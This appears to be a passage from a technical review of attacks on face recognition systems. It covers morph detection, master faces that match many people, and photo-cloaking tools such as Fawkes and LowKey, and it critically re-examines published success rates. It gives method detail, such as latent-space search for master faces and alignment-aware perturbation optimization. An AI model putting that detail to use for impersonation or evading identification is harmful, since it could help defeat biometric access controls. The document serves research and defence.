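Sadman and colleagues acknowledge that InsightFace doesn't claim to protect against swaps, morphs or prints. Their preliminary tests suggested that the project had no countermeasures, and they encourage its developers to add some where applicable. They also mention that InsightFace launched a liveness detection contest independently of their study, so its developers were aware of the problem.

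Building such checks into every matcher would make it less useful, because some applications need to recognise faces in prints. A photo library such as Immich should file a picture of a framed portrait with other photos of the same person, but a door lock should reject it. Both can run the same weights, and only the developer of the finished product knows which behaviour is right.

The necessary check also depends on how the picture gets in, as the next table shows.

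| Picture that reaches the matcher | Correct answer from the matcher | What would stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Print or screen showing the user | Match | Liveness detection at the camera |
| Injected video with the user's face swapped in | Match | A check that the video comes from the camera, and a deepfake detector |
| Morph of the user and another person | Match with both | Morph detection before anyone stores the photo |
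| Swap that keeps only the user's hair and outline | No match | A stricter threshold or a better matcher |

Only the last row describes an error by the matcher, which the makers of a public model can reduce by improving the weights. The first two rows concern the camera and its connection to the software, which are under the control of the company that sells the login system. Panzino, la Cava and colleagues (2024) likewise focus on the complete system in *Evaluating the Integration of Morph Attack Detection in Automated Face Recognition Systems*, writing that systems which identify people by their documents must include manipulation detectors. Someone who downloads InsightFace's weights and connects them directly to a door has left out these detectors, which the weights were never meant to supply.

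Detecting morphs in identity documents is mainly the job of the office that accepts the photo. NIST, the US standards institute, has tested morph detectors as a separate technology since 2018. In one test, it used matchers to help find morphs in applications to renew a document. Each matcher searched earlier photos of 1.6 million people and returned the two best-matching identities. An unaltered photo should closely resemble only the applicant's earlier photos, whereas a morph may also resemble a second person's. A separate program then used the two scores to decide whether the photo was suspicious.

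The best version caught 83% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photo in 1,000. It only works if the database already holds genuine photos of the applicant, so it doesn't help with a first passport. Morphs are also likely to be rare. If one renewal in 10,000 contained a morph, a million renewals would produce 83 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and passport office staff would have to examine them all.

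## Synthetic faces that match many people at once

A master face is a computer-generated face meant to match many people whose photos the attacker has never seen. A morph, by contrast, matches two chosen people and requires photos of both. An attacker with a few master faces could try them one after another on a stranger's account, much as password thieves try common passwords such as "123456". Security researchers call this a dictionary attack.

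The idea comes from fingerprint research, where small phone sensors compare only part of a finger. For faces, *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) reported that attackers with limited resources could make master faces using only models from the internet. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) reported in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* that nine generated faces could match between 44% and 64% of the people in LFW, depending on the matcher.

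### How the search worked

Researchers at Tel Aviv University used three public matchers: dlib, a re-implementation of FaceNet, and SphereFace. They selected one photo of each of the 5,749 people in LFW and looked for the face that matched the most people.

The researchers searched among the faces that StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, generates from lists of 512 numbers. The number of matches rises in whole steps and so has no useful gradient, so they used an evolutionary search. The program produces a batch of lists, generates their faces and counts how many people each face matches. It then draws the next batch from around the best lists. A small neural network, trained during the search, picks out promising lists so the program spends less time on poor ones.

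To test a single master face, the researchers searched for it using 4,038 people and counted matches among the other 1,711. To build a set of nine, they removed everyone the first face matched, searched for the face that matched the most remaining people, and repeated this. The second column of the table shows the best face from a search that drew lists at random.

| Matcher | Best random face, new people | One optimized face, new people | Nine optimized faces, all of LFW |
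|---|---|---|---|
| dlib | 4.73% | 21.56% | 63.92% |
| FaceNet | 9.94% | 16.60% | 43.82% |
| SphereFace | 6.78% | 17.60% | 44.15% |

The single faces did almost as well on new people as on the people used in the search, so they weren't fitted to particular photos. The results for nine faces are less certain, because the researchers used the same 5,749 people to find the faces and to count the matches.

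### What chance predicts

The thresholds for FaceNet and SphereFace gave a false match rate of about 0.1%, so a random face should match about 1.7 of the 1,711 people in the test. The master face for FaceNet matched 284, or 166 times as many. Nine random faces should match at most 0.9% of the people in LFW, or about 52, but the nine optimized faces matched about 2,519, or 49 times as many.

Shmelkin and colleagues used dlib's default threshold of 0.6 and didn't state its FMR, so it has to be estimated. If half of dlib's errors on LFW are false matches, its accuracy of 99.38% corresponds to an FMR of about 0.6%, and the master face matched only about 35 times as many people as expected at that rate. The widely repeated claim that one face can match over 20% of people comes from the dlib result, so it may be partly due to a loose threshold.

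An FMR is an average over many pairs, so a few faces can match far more people than the rest. It is less obvious how one face can match a sixth of a population whose members rarely match each other. Suppose everyone's embedding has a similarity of s to one direction, m, and otherwise points in a random direction. The similarity between two people is then

s² + (1 − s²)c

where c is the similarity between their random parts. With 512 numbers, c is close to zero. If s is 0.35, two people typically have a similarity of about 0.12. At a match threshold of 0.3, almost no two people would match each other, but a face with embedding m would match them all.

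Real embeddings aren't this tidy, but dlib's do lie close together. The researchers found nine points in its embedding space that together match 91.63% of the people in LFW. But such points need not correspond to faces. When the researchers trained a network to turn the nine points into pictures, dlib detected a face in only two of the pictures, and the best one matched about 2% of people.

The table also suggests that the stated FMR may not hold for generated faces. The best random face for FaceNet matched 9.94% of new people, about 100 times the expected share, before any optimization. Some of this excess comes from picking the best face from five searches of 26,400 attempts each, but the paper doesn't report how many people an average generated face matches. If the average is well above 0.1%, the figure of 166 overstates what the search achieved.

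Shmelkin and colleagues conclude that face-based authentication is "extremely vulnerable". However, they used the same matcher for the search and the test each time, and all the people came from one dataset.

### The same faces on other matchers

Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested both groups' published master faces on six newer matchers, including ArcFace and MagFace, using about 53,000 photos from three datasets, including all of LFW. At an FMR of 0.1%, the master faces matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, and their scores resembled those of ordinary strangers.

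Even the 0.31% is doubtful, because it comes from a group of results in which several matchers are reported to have accepted more people at a stricter threshold than at a looser one, which is impossible. The highest rate outside that group is 0.20%.

On LFW, which both groups had used in their searches, the rates were only 0.01% to 0.07%. The people were the same and only the matchers had changed, so the original success depended on the matcher. But Terhörst and colleagues didn't search for new master faces on the newer matchers, so these matchers may still have master faces of their own.

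They addressed that possibility with a theoretical argument about capacity. They assumed a perfect matcher that gives each person one point on a sphere and keeps every two people farther apart than the match distance r. The capacity N is the largest number of people who fit on the sphere. The coverage M is the largest number of them who can lie within r of a master face while remaining more than r from each other. A master face can therefore match at most a share M/N of the people.

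On a circle of radius 1 with r = 0.4, about 16 people fit, and a master face placed between two neighbours matches only those two, or 12.5%. On an ordinary sphere, the share falls to 7.5%. The researchers computed the number of people who fit (N) and the number one master face can match (M) for 3 to 10 dimensions, then fitted formulas to the results. In these formulas, N grows exponentially with the number of dimensions but M grows only with its cube, so the share is practically zero at 128 or 512 dimensions. The researchers warn that the capacity formula gives only a rough idea of N at that scale.

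This argument may fail because N counts every place on the sphere where a person could be, and real people may occupy only a small part of it. In the example with s = 0.35, the matcher separates almost everyone, yet one face matches the whole population. Good separation therefore doesn't rule out master faces. To rule them out, the matcher must also spread people evenly over the sphere, and only measurements can show how evenly real matchers spread them.

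### When master faces transfer

In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues at Idiap and Japan's National Institute of Informatics varied what the attacker knew. They made master faces on three public matchers and tested them on five, using three collections of faces. An attack counted as successful if the master face matched a larger share of people than ordinary strangers' faces did. The table shows how many attacks succeeded when the target matcher resembled the attacker's in different ways, for master faces made with one matcher and one collection.

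| Target matcher compared with the attacker's | Same collection of faces | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture and training photos | 9 of 12 | 7 of 24 |
| Same training photos only | 6 of 16 | 3 of 32 |
| Same architecture only | 0 of 8 | 1 of 16 |
| Neither | 2 of 24 | 1 of 48 |

Attacks almost always failed when the attacker had both the wrong matcher and the wrong collection. Sharing training photos helped more than sharing an architecture. In FaceSec, Tong and colleagues found the opposite for pixel changes. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' argument that master faces lie in crowded regions of the embedding space, which arise partly because the training photos are unbalanced. Children and elderly people were rare in the training data, so the matchers may separate them poorly. Six of the eight master faces in the main tests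 were boys or elderly men.

It was easy for a master face to count as a success. The thresholds were loose, with normal FMRs from 0.3% to 14.3%, and in one test set a single match among 58 people was enough to exceed the normal rate for several matchers. But some effects were too large for loose thresholds to explain fully. When tested on the matcher used to make it, one master face matched 34.7% of people in LFW's evaluation set, compared with a normal FMR of 3.3%. Another, also tested on the matcher used to make it, matched 8.1%, which is 27 times the normal 0.3%.

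The researchers also photographed two of the master faces on paper and on a laptop screen. Without liveness detection, these photos produced false matches at a rate above the normal FMR in 19 of 24 tests. But the normal FMR in these tests was already above 10%, and the best printed or displayed face only roughly doubled it. Printing weakens a master face less than an adversarial pattern because a master face doesn't depend on exact pixel values.

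### Current matchers

For several years, evidence suggested that only older matchers were vulnerable to master faces. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for master faces that work on newer ones. Their method first chooses the points in embedding space that together cover the most people, then generates faces close to those points. They assume that the attacker has access to the same matcher as the target, but has no photo of the victim and only a few login attempts.

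They searched with photos of 93,431 people and tested the results on LFW and on 10,572 people from CASIA-WebFace. The table gives the share of LFW faces matched at an FMR of 0.01%, first by random photos of real people and then by optimized faces.

| Matcher | 5 random | 5 optimized | 30 random | 30 optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 0.054% | 0.441% | 0.325% | 1.685% |
| ArcFace | 0.048% | 0.388% | 0.286% | 1.510% |
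| AdaFace, with a vision transformer | 0.046% | 0.175% | 0.273% | 0.897% |
| Amazon's commercial service | 0.049% | 0.143% | 0.294% | 0.817% |

The random photos matched almost exactly as many people as the FMR predicts, a check the Tel Aviv study lacked. Master faces therefore do exist for current matchers, including a commercial one, but they are much weaker than the early results suggested. Even at the looser FMR of 0.1%, five optimized faces matched at most 2.9% of LFW, while a single face in 2021 had matched 16.6% with FaceNet. At an FMR of about 0.1%, only the Tel Aviv tests of FaceNet and SphereFace produced success rates that high. In those tests, the researchers had access to the matcher itself and used LFW throughout. Nguyen and colleagues also found rates that high, including on ArcFace and on another collection of faces, but only at thresholds with normal FMRs above 2%.

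Paik and colleagues report improvements of up to 9.5 times over random photos. The largest came from ElasticFace at an FMR of 0.001%, where five faces matched 0.076% of LFW, or about one target in 1,300. On CASIA-WebFace, the same setting gave an improvement of 4 times, but that figure rests on about four matched people, so improvement figures at this threshold are unreliable.

The new faces also transfer to some extent. Thirty faces made on a 100-layer InsightFace network matched 7.5% to 9.0% of LFW on the three other public matchers at an FMR of 0.1%, compared with about 3% for random photos. On AdaFace, they did slightly better than the faces made for it. All four networks are modern and use margin losses, so they may crowd similar people together. The 2021 faces came from older models that were less alike. On Amazon's service, the transferred faces matched 3.7%, barely more than the 2.9%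 for random photos.

A small advantage matters more in identification. For a door with 100 enrolled people, an ArcFace matcher and an FMR of 0.01%, five random photos would open it about 5% of the time and five master faces about 32%, assuming the matches are independent. These tests used digital images without liveness detection, so an impostor at a real door would also have to get a print or screen past the camera. Using a stricter threshold to reduce the FMR from 0.1% to 0.01% cut the share of LFW that the five ArcFace master faces matched from 2.9% to 0.39%.

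## Photo-cloaking tools built on public models

Companies such as Clearview AI, which had gathered more than 3 billion photos from the internet by early 2020, use scraped photos to identify strangers. Cloaking tools slightly alter photos before people post them, so that a system built from the scraped copies later fails to recognise those people. The technique resembles the digital dodging attacks on public models, but its users want privacy. The two best-known tools are Fawkes, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in July 2020, and LowKey, which was released as a web application in January 2021.

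### How a cloak works

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, explain the method with a user called Alice, whose computer runs a surrogate face recognition model f. The program first searches a public collection of faces for a person T whose embeddings are far from Alice's. For each of Alice's photos x, it picks a photo z of T and looks for the change δ that minimizes

|f(x + δ) − f(z)|

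while keeping the visible difference between x and x + δ below a limit. The cloaked photo still looks like Alice to her friends, but the surrogate places it close to T.

If a company trains on these photos, its model learns to associate Alice with the wrong part of the embedding space. When a street camera later takes an ordinary photo of her, the photo's embedding falls where her real face belongs, and the model returns the name of whoever is closest. This works even if T isn't in the company's system, as long as other people are. The cloak worked in 68% of cases with only two people in the model, and in over 99% with more than six.

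Alice can't inspect the company's model, so a cloak she builds on another model has to transfer to it. Shan and colleagues found few large public models at the time, so they trained four surrogates themselves on two public photo collections. Cloaks protected every user when the company's model was built on the same network as the surrogate, but moved the embeddings much less when it was built on a different one. The researchers restored the effect by first training the surrogate adversarially. A surrogate trained this way doesn't respond to fragile patterns that affect only one network, so the search has to find changes that also work on others. The resulting cloaks protected users in 95% to 100% of cases.

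LowKey has no target person and pushes the embedding away from the original in whatever direction works. For a single surrogate, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, write the quantity to maximize as

(|f(A(x)) − f(A(x′))|² + |f(A(x)) − f(A(G(x′)))|²) / |f(A(x))| − γD(x, x′)

Here x′ is the altered photo. A finds, aligns and resizes the face, and G blurs the picture slightly. D measures the visible difference, and γ sets how much that difference counts. The second term favours changes that still work after blurring. Because the formula includes A, LowKey also favours changes that still work after alignment, a step most later methods dropped. The released tool uses several surrogates at once.

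The most striking claim for Fawkes was a 100% success rate against three commercial services. Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 cloaked photos of a team member to each service, then tested it with 32 ordinary photos of the same person. The table shows how often each service failed to recognise that person.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
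| Microsoft Azure | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The adversarial training clearly mattered, since an ordinary cloak gave no protection on Face++. But 32 photos of one person aren't enough to establish a 100% success rate. A cloak that failed on 9% of photos would still succeed on all 32 about one time in twenty.

Shan and colleagues also claimed a success rate above 80% when half of the photos the company held were uncloaked, provided the user added a fake second identity to confuse the model. Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021 and more than 840,000 by May 2022, though the people who downloaded it may not have cloaked any photos.

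### Stored photos and new photos

A matcher compares a stored photo with a new one, and a person can try to interfere with either. Cloaking alters the stored photo, which researchers call poisoning. Printed glasses and hat stickers alter the new photo, which they call evasion. Many systems don't train on the scraped photos but run them through a finished model and store the resulting templates. In those systems, a cloak produces a misleading template.

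Cosine similarity is the same whichever photo comes first, so poisoning and evasion are the same mathematical problem when there is one stored photo and a fixed model. In practice, however, someone who wears adversarial glasses only has to control their own appearance on camera, while someone who cloaks has to control every photo the system might store, including those posted by friends and employers. The University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* acknowledges that Fawkes has no effect on models built from legitimately obtained images, such as those used by law enforcement.

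A cloak also has to work on models that the operator may adopt years later, whereas the wearer of the glasses can choose a pattern after the operator has chosen a model.

### A posted photo cannot be changed

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), the best-known critique of cloaking, centers on this difference in timing. Once a company has copied a cloaked photo, the user can't improve the cloak, and the company can keep the photo until it has a model that the cloak doesn't fool. If users then switch to a stronger tool, the company can ignore their new photos and rely on the old ones, because faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race between cloaking tools and face recognition.

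The researchers tested the argument on FaceScrub, which has over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each test, one person cloaked all the photos that the company would store, and the system tried to identify that person in other, uncloaked photos. They repeated this with 20 people and averaged the results. The tools worked on an older model trained on CASIA-WebFace, the kind of model they were built to fool. Its error rate was 8% for people without cloaks and 55% to 77% for people with them.

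The simplest way for a company to defeat the cloaks is to use a different model. The first version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on its own surrogate, the CASIA-WebFace model. Version 1.0, from April 2021, used a newer surrogate and caused a 100% error rate on it. This version also worked on FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace, but failed on MagFace and on a version of OpenAI's general image model, CLIP, that the researchers had trained further on faces. LowKey worked on MagFace but also failed on CLIP.

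These failures are weaker evidence about future models than they seem, because both tools failed on models that already existed or were just appearing. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The failures show poor transfer to models that the tools' makers hadn't used. An object recognition experiment gives better evidence about later models. Pictures altered to fool four networks available in 2015 transferred well to other networks of that period but hardly at all to much later ones.

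Because anyone can run Fawkes or LowKey, a company that doesn't want to wait can cloak a public set of faces and train its model to give cloaked and ordinary photos of the same person similar embeddings. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with half of the people in FaceScrub. Afterwards, the model's error rate was no higher for people with cloaked photos than for everyone else.

This training reduces accuracy much less than the adversarial training in RobFR, where the attacker could respond to the new model. Here, the company's model only has to resist cloaks that are already in the photos and can't be changed in response. A company can also keep its most accurate model and use the resistant one only when the first finds no confident match. In the researchers' test, this combination was at least as accurate on ordinary photos as MagFace alone, and fewer than 2% of those photos needed both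 models.

Companies can also detect cloaks. A detector trained on photos of 25 people found 99.8% of the cloaked photos of 20 other people, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. A company could use such a detector to discard cloaked photos and keep any uncloaked ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that detection creates a new risk, because the police might take an interest in people who try to hide.

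A single uncloaked photo made the cloaks ineffective, even when the person had cloaked all the others. Fawkes claimed 80% protection with half the photos uncloaked, but that depended on adding a fake identity. Many people already had uncloaked photos online before 2020, and a company could use only those. This is the strongest practical objection to cloaking for most people, because it would apply even to a perfect cloak.

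The experiments made the company's task easier by using only photos that were already aligned and labelled with the right name, but harder by counting only the system's first guess. A police officer looking through 50 candidates might still find the right person when the first guess is wrong.

Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's makers, predicted short-term countermeasures in UChicago CS but expected tools like Fawkes to keep a significant role in the long run. A better version can protect new photos, but it doesn't protect old ones. When people in the experiment had cloaked half of their photos with the first version of Fawkes and half with version 1.0, the error rate on the newer surrogate was 6%, compared with 100% when they had cloaked all of them with version 1.0.

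Something similar may have happened to a real service. In 2021, Fawkes's makers noticed that Microsoft had changed its Azure service and that the released version of Fawkes no longer worked as well against it. An outsider can't tell whether Microsoft trained its model on cloaked photos or introduced a better one. Either way, the cloaks on photos that people had already posted would be less effective.

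Cloaking may still delay recognition by a company that uses an older model and never looks for cloaks, which is a modest benefit for people who would post their photos anyway. But people who post only because they trust the cloak have less privacy than if they had posted nothing.

### The face detector matters too

Croft and colleagues showed that whether a cloak works on the model it was made for can depend on how the system prepares the photo. The critique assumes that the cloak at least works on that model. In their test, which used 3,000 photos of 300 people, Croft and colleagues gave each attack full access to the target, an ArcFace model, and varied only the face detector and the resizing method. They tested seven detectors and four resizing methods.

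The table shows some results for a version of LowKey that used the MTCNN detector when making the cloaks. Each target system had its own match threshold, set to give a false match rate (FMR) of 5%.

| Detector in the target system | Similarity to the original photo | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | −0.58 | 100% |
| RetinaFace | −0.01 | 99% |
| OpenCV | 0.39 | 66% |
| CenterFace | 0.46 | 94% |
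| dlib | 0.56 | 96% |

Each detector draws a slightly different box around the face, so the model receives a different crop. The attack loses much of its effect when the crop is far from the one it was made for. In the worst case, changing the detector reduced LowKey's success rate from 100% to 22%. Changing the resizing method made little difference as long as the crop stayed the same.

The cloaked photos resemble the originals more with dlib than with OpenCV, yet the attack succeeds more often with dlib. The match threshold must therefore have been much higher for dlib, probably because the model gives photos of different people higher similarity scores when dlib crops them. A high success rate with dlib may reflect poor matching on these crops more than a cloak that survived.

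Cloaking a photo can also shift the box that a detector draws around the face. When the researchers ran MTCNN again on the altered photos, the new boxes overlapped the old ones by about 94%. This shift weakened the attack even though the detector was the same, raising LowKey's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30. To counter this, the researchers had each attack use a random mix of detectors and resizing methods at every step, which raised LowKey's success rate against OpenCV from 66% to 90%.

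Croft and colleagues used photos that were already aligned and left alignment for later work.

### Thirteen methods re-examined

In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined face alignment in thirteen methods from 2021 to 2026 for protecting photos from face recognition, reading the released code where it existed. Seven methods shrank the whole photo to the model's input size, four used only a detector's box, and one was undocumented. Only TIP-IM, from 2021, detected and aligned the face as a real system would. Three methods had no released evaluation script, so the claim about missing alignment covers only the later methods whose evaluations the researchers could read.

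Neither Fawkes nor LowKey is among the thirteen. Fawkes's code contains no comparable benchmark, and LowKey's developers didn't release their source code. The criticism concerns their successors, whose developers often report protection above 90%.

To measure the effect of alignment, Parlayıcı and colleagues altered 1,000 photos and scored each one twice, once as a whole photo and once after detection, alignment and cropping. They used four older matchers, building each attack with three and testing it on the fourth. An attack succeeded if the altered photo no longer matched the original at an FMR of 1%.

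The first attack was the standard momentum attack from RobFR. The second was a budget-allocating attack, which decides how much each pixel may change and concentrates the changes on the face. The researchers disclose that this second attack is their own earlier work, and it was still under review when they wrote. They also tested both attacks on three InsightFace models that they hadn't used as surrogates.

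| Matcher | Momentum, whole photo | Momentum, aligned | Budget-allocating, whole photo | Budget-allocating, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older matchers, average | 54.8% | 24.4% | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| buffalo_l | 31.1% | 0.6% | 69.0% | 25.8% |
| buffalo_s | 58.9% | 5.9% | 91.3% | 73.1% |
| antelopev2 | 32.6% | 0.7% | 66.2% | 20.5% |

On the older matchers, alignment removed 30.5 of the momentum attack's 54.8 percentage points and 6.9 of the budget-allocating attack's 92.9. On buffalo_l and antelopev2, the momentum attack had almost no effect after alignment. Anyone relying on the whole-photo result would think they were protected about a third of the time, but the real matcher would almost always recognise them.

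The loss of 30.5 points is partly due to a flaw in the experiment. The researchers made these attacks using photos with the wrong brightness scaling for FaceNet, one of the surrogates. In a smaller run with the correct scaling, the momentum attack fell from 60.2% to 38.3%, a loss of about 22 points. Even then, it lost most of its effect on the InsightFace models.

The comparison also favours the researchers' own attack, which is allowed to change some pixels by up to about 26 brightness steps, while the momentum attack is limited to 16. However, the researchers ran their attack unmodified, and the correction lowers their earlier results.

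### Why alignment weakens the changes

Alignment discards the edges of the photo, which might remove some of the protection. To check this, Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps one at a time and measured the change in the attack success rate, in percentage points.

| Step | Momentum attack | Budget-allocating attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Resampling at the aligned scale | −26.6 | −9.5 |
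| Rotation | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Landmarks moved by the attack | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

Most of the loss comes from resampling. The photos were 256 pixels wide, and most of the matchers take images 112 pixels wide as input. Shrinking the whole photo samples it about every 2.3 pixels. The aligned crop uses only about 199 pixels of the original width, so it is sampled about every 1.8 pixels and the face comes out 1.28 times as large.

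The effect of an attack can depend on where the shrinking step samples the image. Suppose an attack changes neighbouring pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 brightness steps, and the shrinking step keeps every second pixel, starting with the first. The model receives a change of +8 everywhere. If the samples move by one pixel, it receives −8 everywhere. If they move by half a pixel, each sample blends two neighbours and the changes cancel out.

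The momentum attack depends on such fine patterns. Moving the samples by half the distance between them, with the scale and crop unchanged, reduced its success rate on one matcher from 66.0% to 10.5%. The same shift reduced the budget-allocating attack's success rate by at most 3.5 points on any matcher, because most of that attack's changes are smooth. This attack weakened only when the size of the face changed.

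The last step in the table slightly helps the person in the photo. The altered pixels move the detector's estimates of the eyes, nose and mouth by about 2.6 pixels, so the system aligns the face badly. Croft and colleagues found that moving the crop harmed the attack, but their changes were made for one exact crop, while these were made for the whole photo.

The results don't depend on Parlayıcı and colleagues' own alignment code. When they used InsightFace's complete software instead, the momentum attack lost 38 to 55 points on the same three models. They had expected cropping to a detector's box, without alignment, to give results between those for whole photos and aligned faces. But on buffalo_l the attack succeeded in 3.7% of cases with the box, about the same as with alignment, and on buffalo_s it succeeded less often with the box than with alignment. Cropping to a box therefore isn't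 an intermediate step between using whole photos and testing realistically.

### Copied thresholds

Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four match thresholds, one for each of the older matchers. The earliest copy that Parlayıcı and colleagues could date is from July 2021. The code of seven later methods contains the same numbers to six decimal places, and none of the papers explains where they came from. The label in the original code gives their false match rate as 1%.

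A threshold only has its stated FMR if the photos are prepared in the same way as those used to set it. Whole photos of strangers have similar framing and backgrounds, so their embeddings are more alike than those of aligned faces. The copied thresholds produced false matches in 2.3% to 5.4% of comparisons between strangers on whole photos, but in 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned faces, which is closer to the intended 1%.

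The copied thresholds were therefore too low for whole photos, so they understated the success of dodging and overstated that of impersonation. Under these thresholds, alignment appeared to lower the momentum attack's success rate by only 19.3 points. For impersonation, the researchers re-ran AMT-GAN and DiffAM, two published methods that add makeup to a face. Correcting the thresholds reduced AMT-GAN's success rate from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%.

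With the correct thresholds, alignment made no clear difference to AMT-GAN, while DiffAM did better with it. The claim about missing alignment therefore applies to dodging, while the claim about thresholds matters more for impersonation. The DiffAM paper reported a success rate of 75.8%, which Parlayıcı and colleagues couldn't reproduce. They don't attribute the difference to thresholds, because DiffAM's own scoring program gave nearly the same low result on their files.

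### A measure without a threshold

Comparing success rates can hide how much alignment weakens an attack. Suppose the similarity between an altered photo and its original is 0.15 for the whole photo and 0.25 after alignment. With a threshold of 0.2, alignment turns a success into a failure. If the two scores are −0.15 and −0.05, similarity rises by the same 0.1, but the attack still succeeds and the success rate doesn't change.

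Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also report the paired cosine shift:

Δcos = cos(whole) − cos(aligned)

Both terms compare the same altered photo with its original. A negative shift means the matcher rates the two as more similar after alignment, so the whole-photo test overstates the protection. The formula has no threshold, so readers can accept the alignment result even if they dispute the researchers' thresholds.

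Alignment reduced the momentum attack's success rate by 2.7 percentage points at a strength of 8 brightness steps, 22.2 at 16 and 5.2 at 32. The underlying shift in similarity hardly changed, staying between −0.028 and −0.037. The drops in success rate differed so much because the weakest attack seldom succeeded even without alignment, while the strongest still produced more similarity than it needed.

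The shift doesn't show how many people a system would recognise, which depends on the threshold. Averaging the shift across models can also hide opposite effects. For the budget-allocating attack, the researchers report that the shift was 10.7 times as large on the three InsightFace models (−0.142) as on the four older matchers (−0.013). But one older matcher, MobileFace, shifted strongly in the opposite direction. Without it, the older matchers average −0.063, and the ratio falls to about 2.3.

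Skipping alignment also changes which methods look best. TIP-IM makes its changes on the aligned face, so the researchers predicted beforehand that whole-photo tests would understate its performance. Its success rate was 17.8% on whole photos and 42.9% after alignment. In a comparison of four attacks, it scored far below the other three on whole photos but within their range once every face was aligned.

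### The proposed repair and two commercial services

The fix is to include alignment in the search. The warp that aligns a face is differentiable, so the gradient can pass through it to the pixels of the full photo. Parlayıcı and colleagues also vary the landmark positions slightly, because detectors disagree about them, and alternate between aligned and whole photos so that the result works on both. They credit LowKey with using alignment this way in 2021.

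After the repair, the momentum attack's success rate on aligned photos rose from 24.4% to 74.6% on the older matchers, and the budget-allocating attack's rose from 86.0% to 98.2%. On buffalo_l, the rates rose from 0.6% to 38.6% and from 25.8% to 81.6%, respectively. For the budget-allocating attack on the older matchers, varying the photo's size during the search gave about half of the gain alone, and the rest came from knowing how systems align faces.

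The researchers then tried about 100 of the photos on Face++ and Amazon Rekognition, which prepare photos in their own way. They set the threshold for Face++ using 300 pairs of strangers. For Rekognition, the table uses Amazon's documented match threshold. The laboratory columns show results for the same attacks on one of the older matchers.

| Attack | Laboratory, whole photo | Laboratory, aligned | Face++ | Rekognition |
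|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Momentum, repaired | 76.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Budget-allocating | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |
| Budget-allocating, repaired | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 74.0% |

The aligned laboratory test predicted the Face++ results with an average error of 7.2 points, compared with 31.7 for the whole-photo test, but it predicted the Rekognition results less well. The services also run different models from the laboratory's, so alignment can't explain the whole gap between laboratory and service results. The gains from the repair are more convincing because they compare two attacks on the same photos and the same service.

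The exact rates on Rekognition mean less, because none of the 300 pairs of strangers scored above 10 on its scale of 0 to 100, so the test can't identify a single threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of 1%. The repaired momentum attack's success rate ranges from 9% to 65% across the thresholds consistent with the test.

All of these tests compare an altered photo with its own original, which is the easiest match a system could face. A scraper would compare a cloaked photo with a different photo, taken later. In a further test on 142 people, the momentum attack succeeded after alignment in about 65% of cases against other photos of the same person, compared with 37% against the original photo. The whole-photo rates were 92% and 75%, so alignment still reduced the attack's success. The researchers don't report how often unaltered photos failed to match in this test, so it's unclear how much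 of the higher success came from the attack.

That test still differs from the situation Fawkes was designed for, because it checks one altered photo against several ordinary ones. A scraper's collection would hold many cloaked photos of Alice, and a new picture of her only has to match one of them.

The altered photos may also be less acceptable to users. Fawkes limits structural dissimilarity, its measure of visible difference, to 0.007. By the usual formula, the image quality figures from Parlayıcı and colleagues convert to about 0.18 for the momentum attack and 0.055 for their own attack, and the repair hardly changes either value. Meeting the Fawkes limit would require weaker changes to the photos and probably reduce protection.

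The repair also doesn't answer Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' objection. It fits cloaks to the way current systems align faces, but a company can still train on the new tool's output or wait for a better model. The repaired attacks already did worse on buffalo_l than on the older matchers, and Parlayıcı and colleagues didn't test them on a model trained to resist them.

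## How findings on public models carry over to commercial services

RobFR's altered photos fooled Microsoft's service, and the repaired cloaks fooled Amazon Rekognition, even though both were made using only public models. An attacker can make such attacks more effective by training a surrogate model that imitates the service more closely for one victim, or by using the similarity scores that some services return.

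### A surrogate trained for one victim

Tang, Wang and Zhang tried the first approach on a product from SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, in *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (2018). They assumed that attackers couldn't send the product any pictures before the real attempt, because a cash machine, for example, might alert the cardholder after one failure. SenseTime had trained the product on more than 20 million photos of about a million people. The researchers had about 4 million photos from MegaFace, a public collection, and trained their own surrogates instead of downloading any.

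A laboratory experiment first measured how the amount of training data affects attack transfer. The target was a 101-layer network trained on 1.9 million photos, and each attack combined four surrogate models with the same architecture.

| Photos used to train each surrogate | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 98.8% | 25.2% |
| 600,000 | 81.3% | 17.5% |
| 60,000 | 34.5% | 7.1% |

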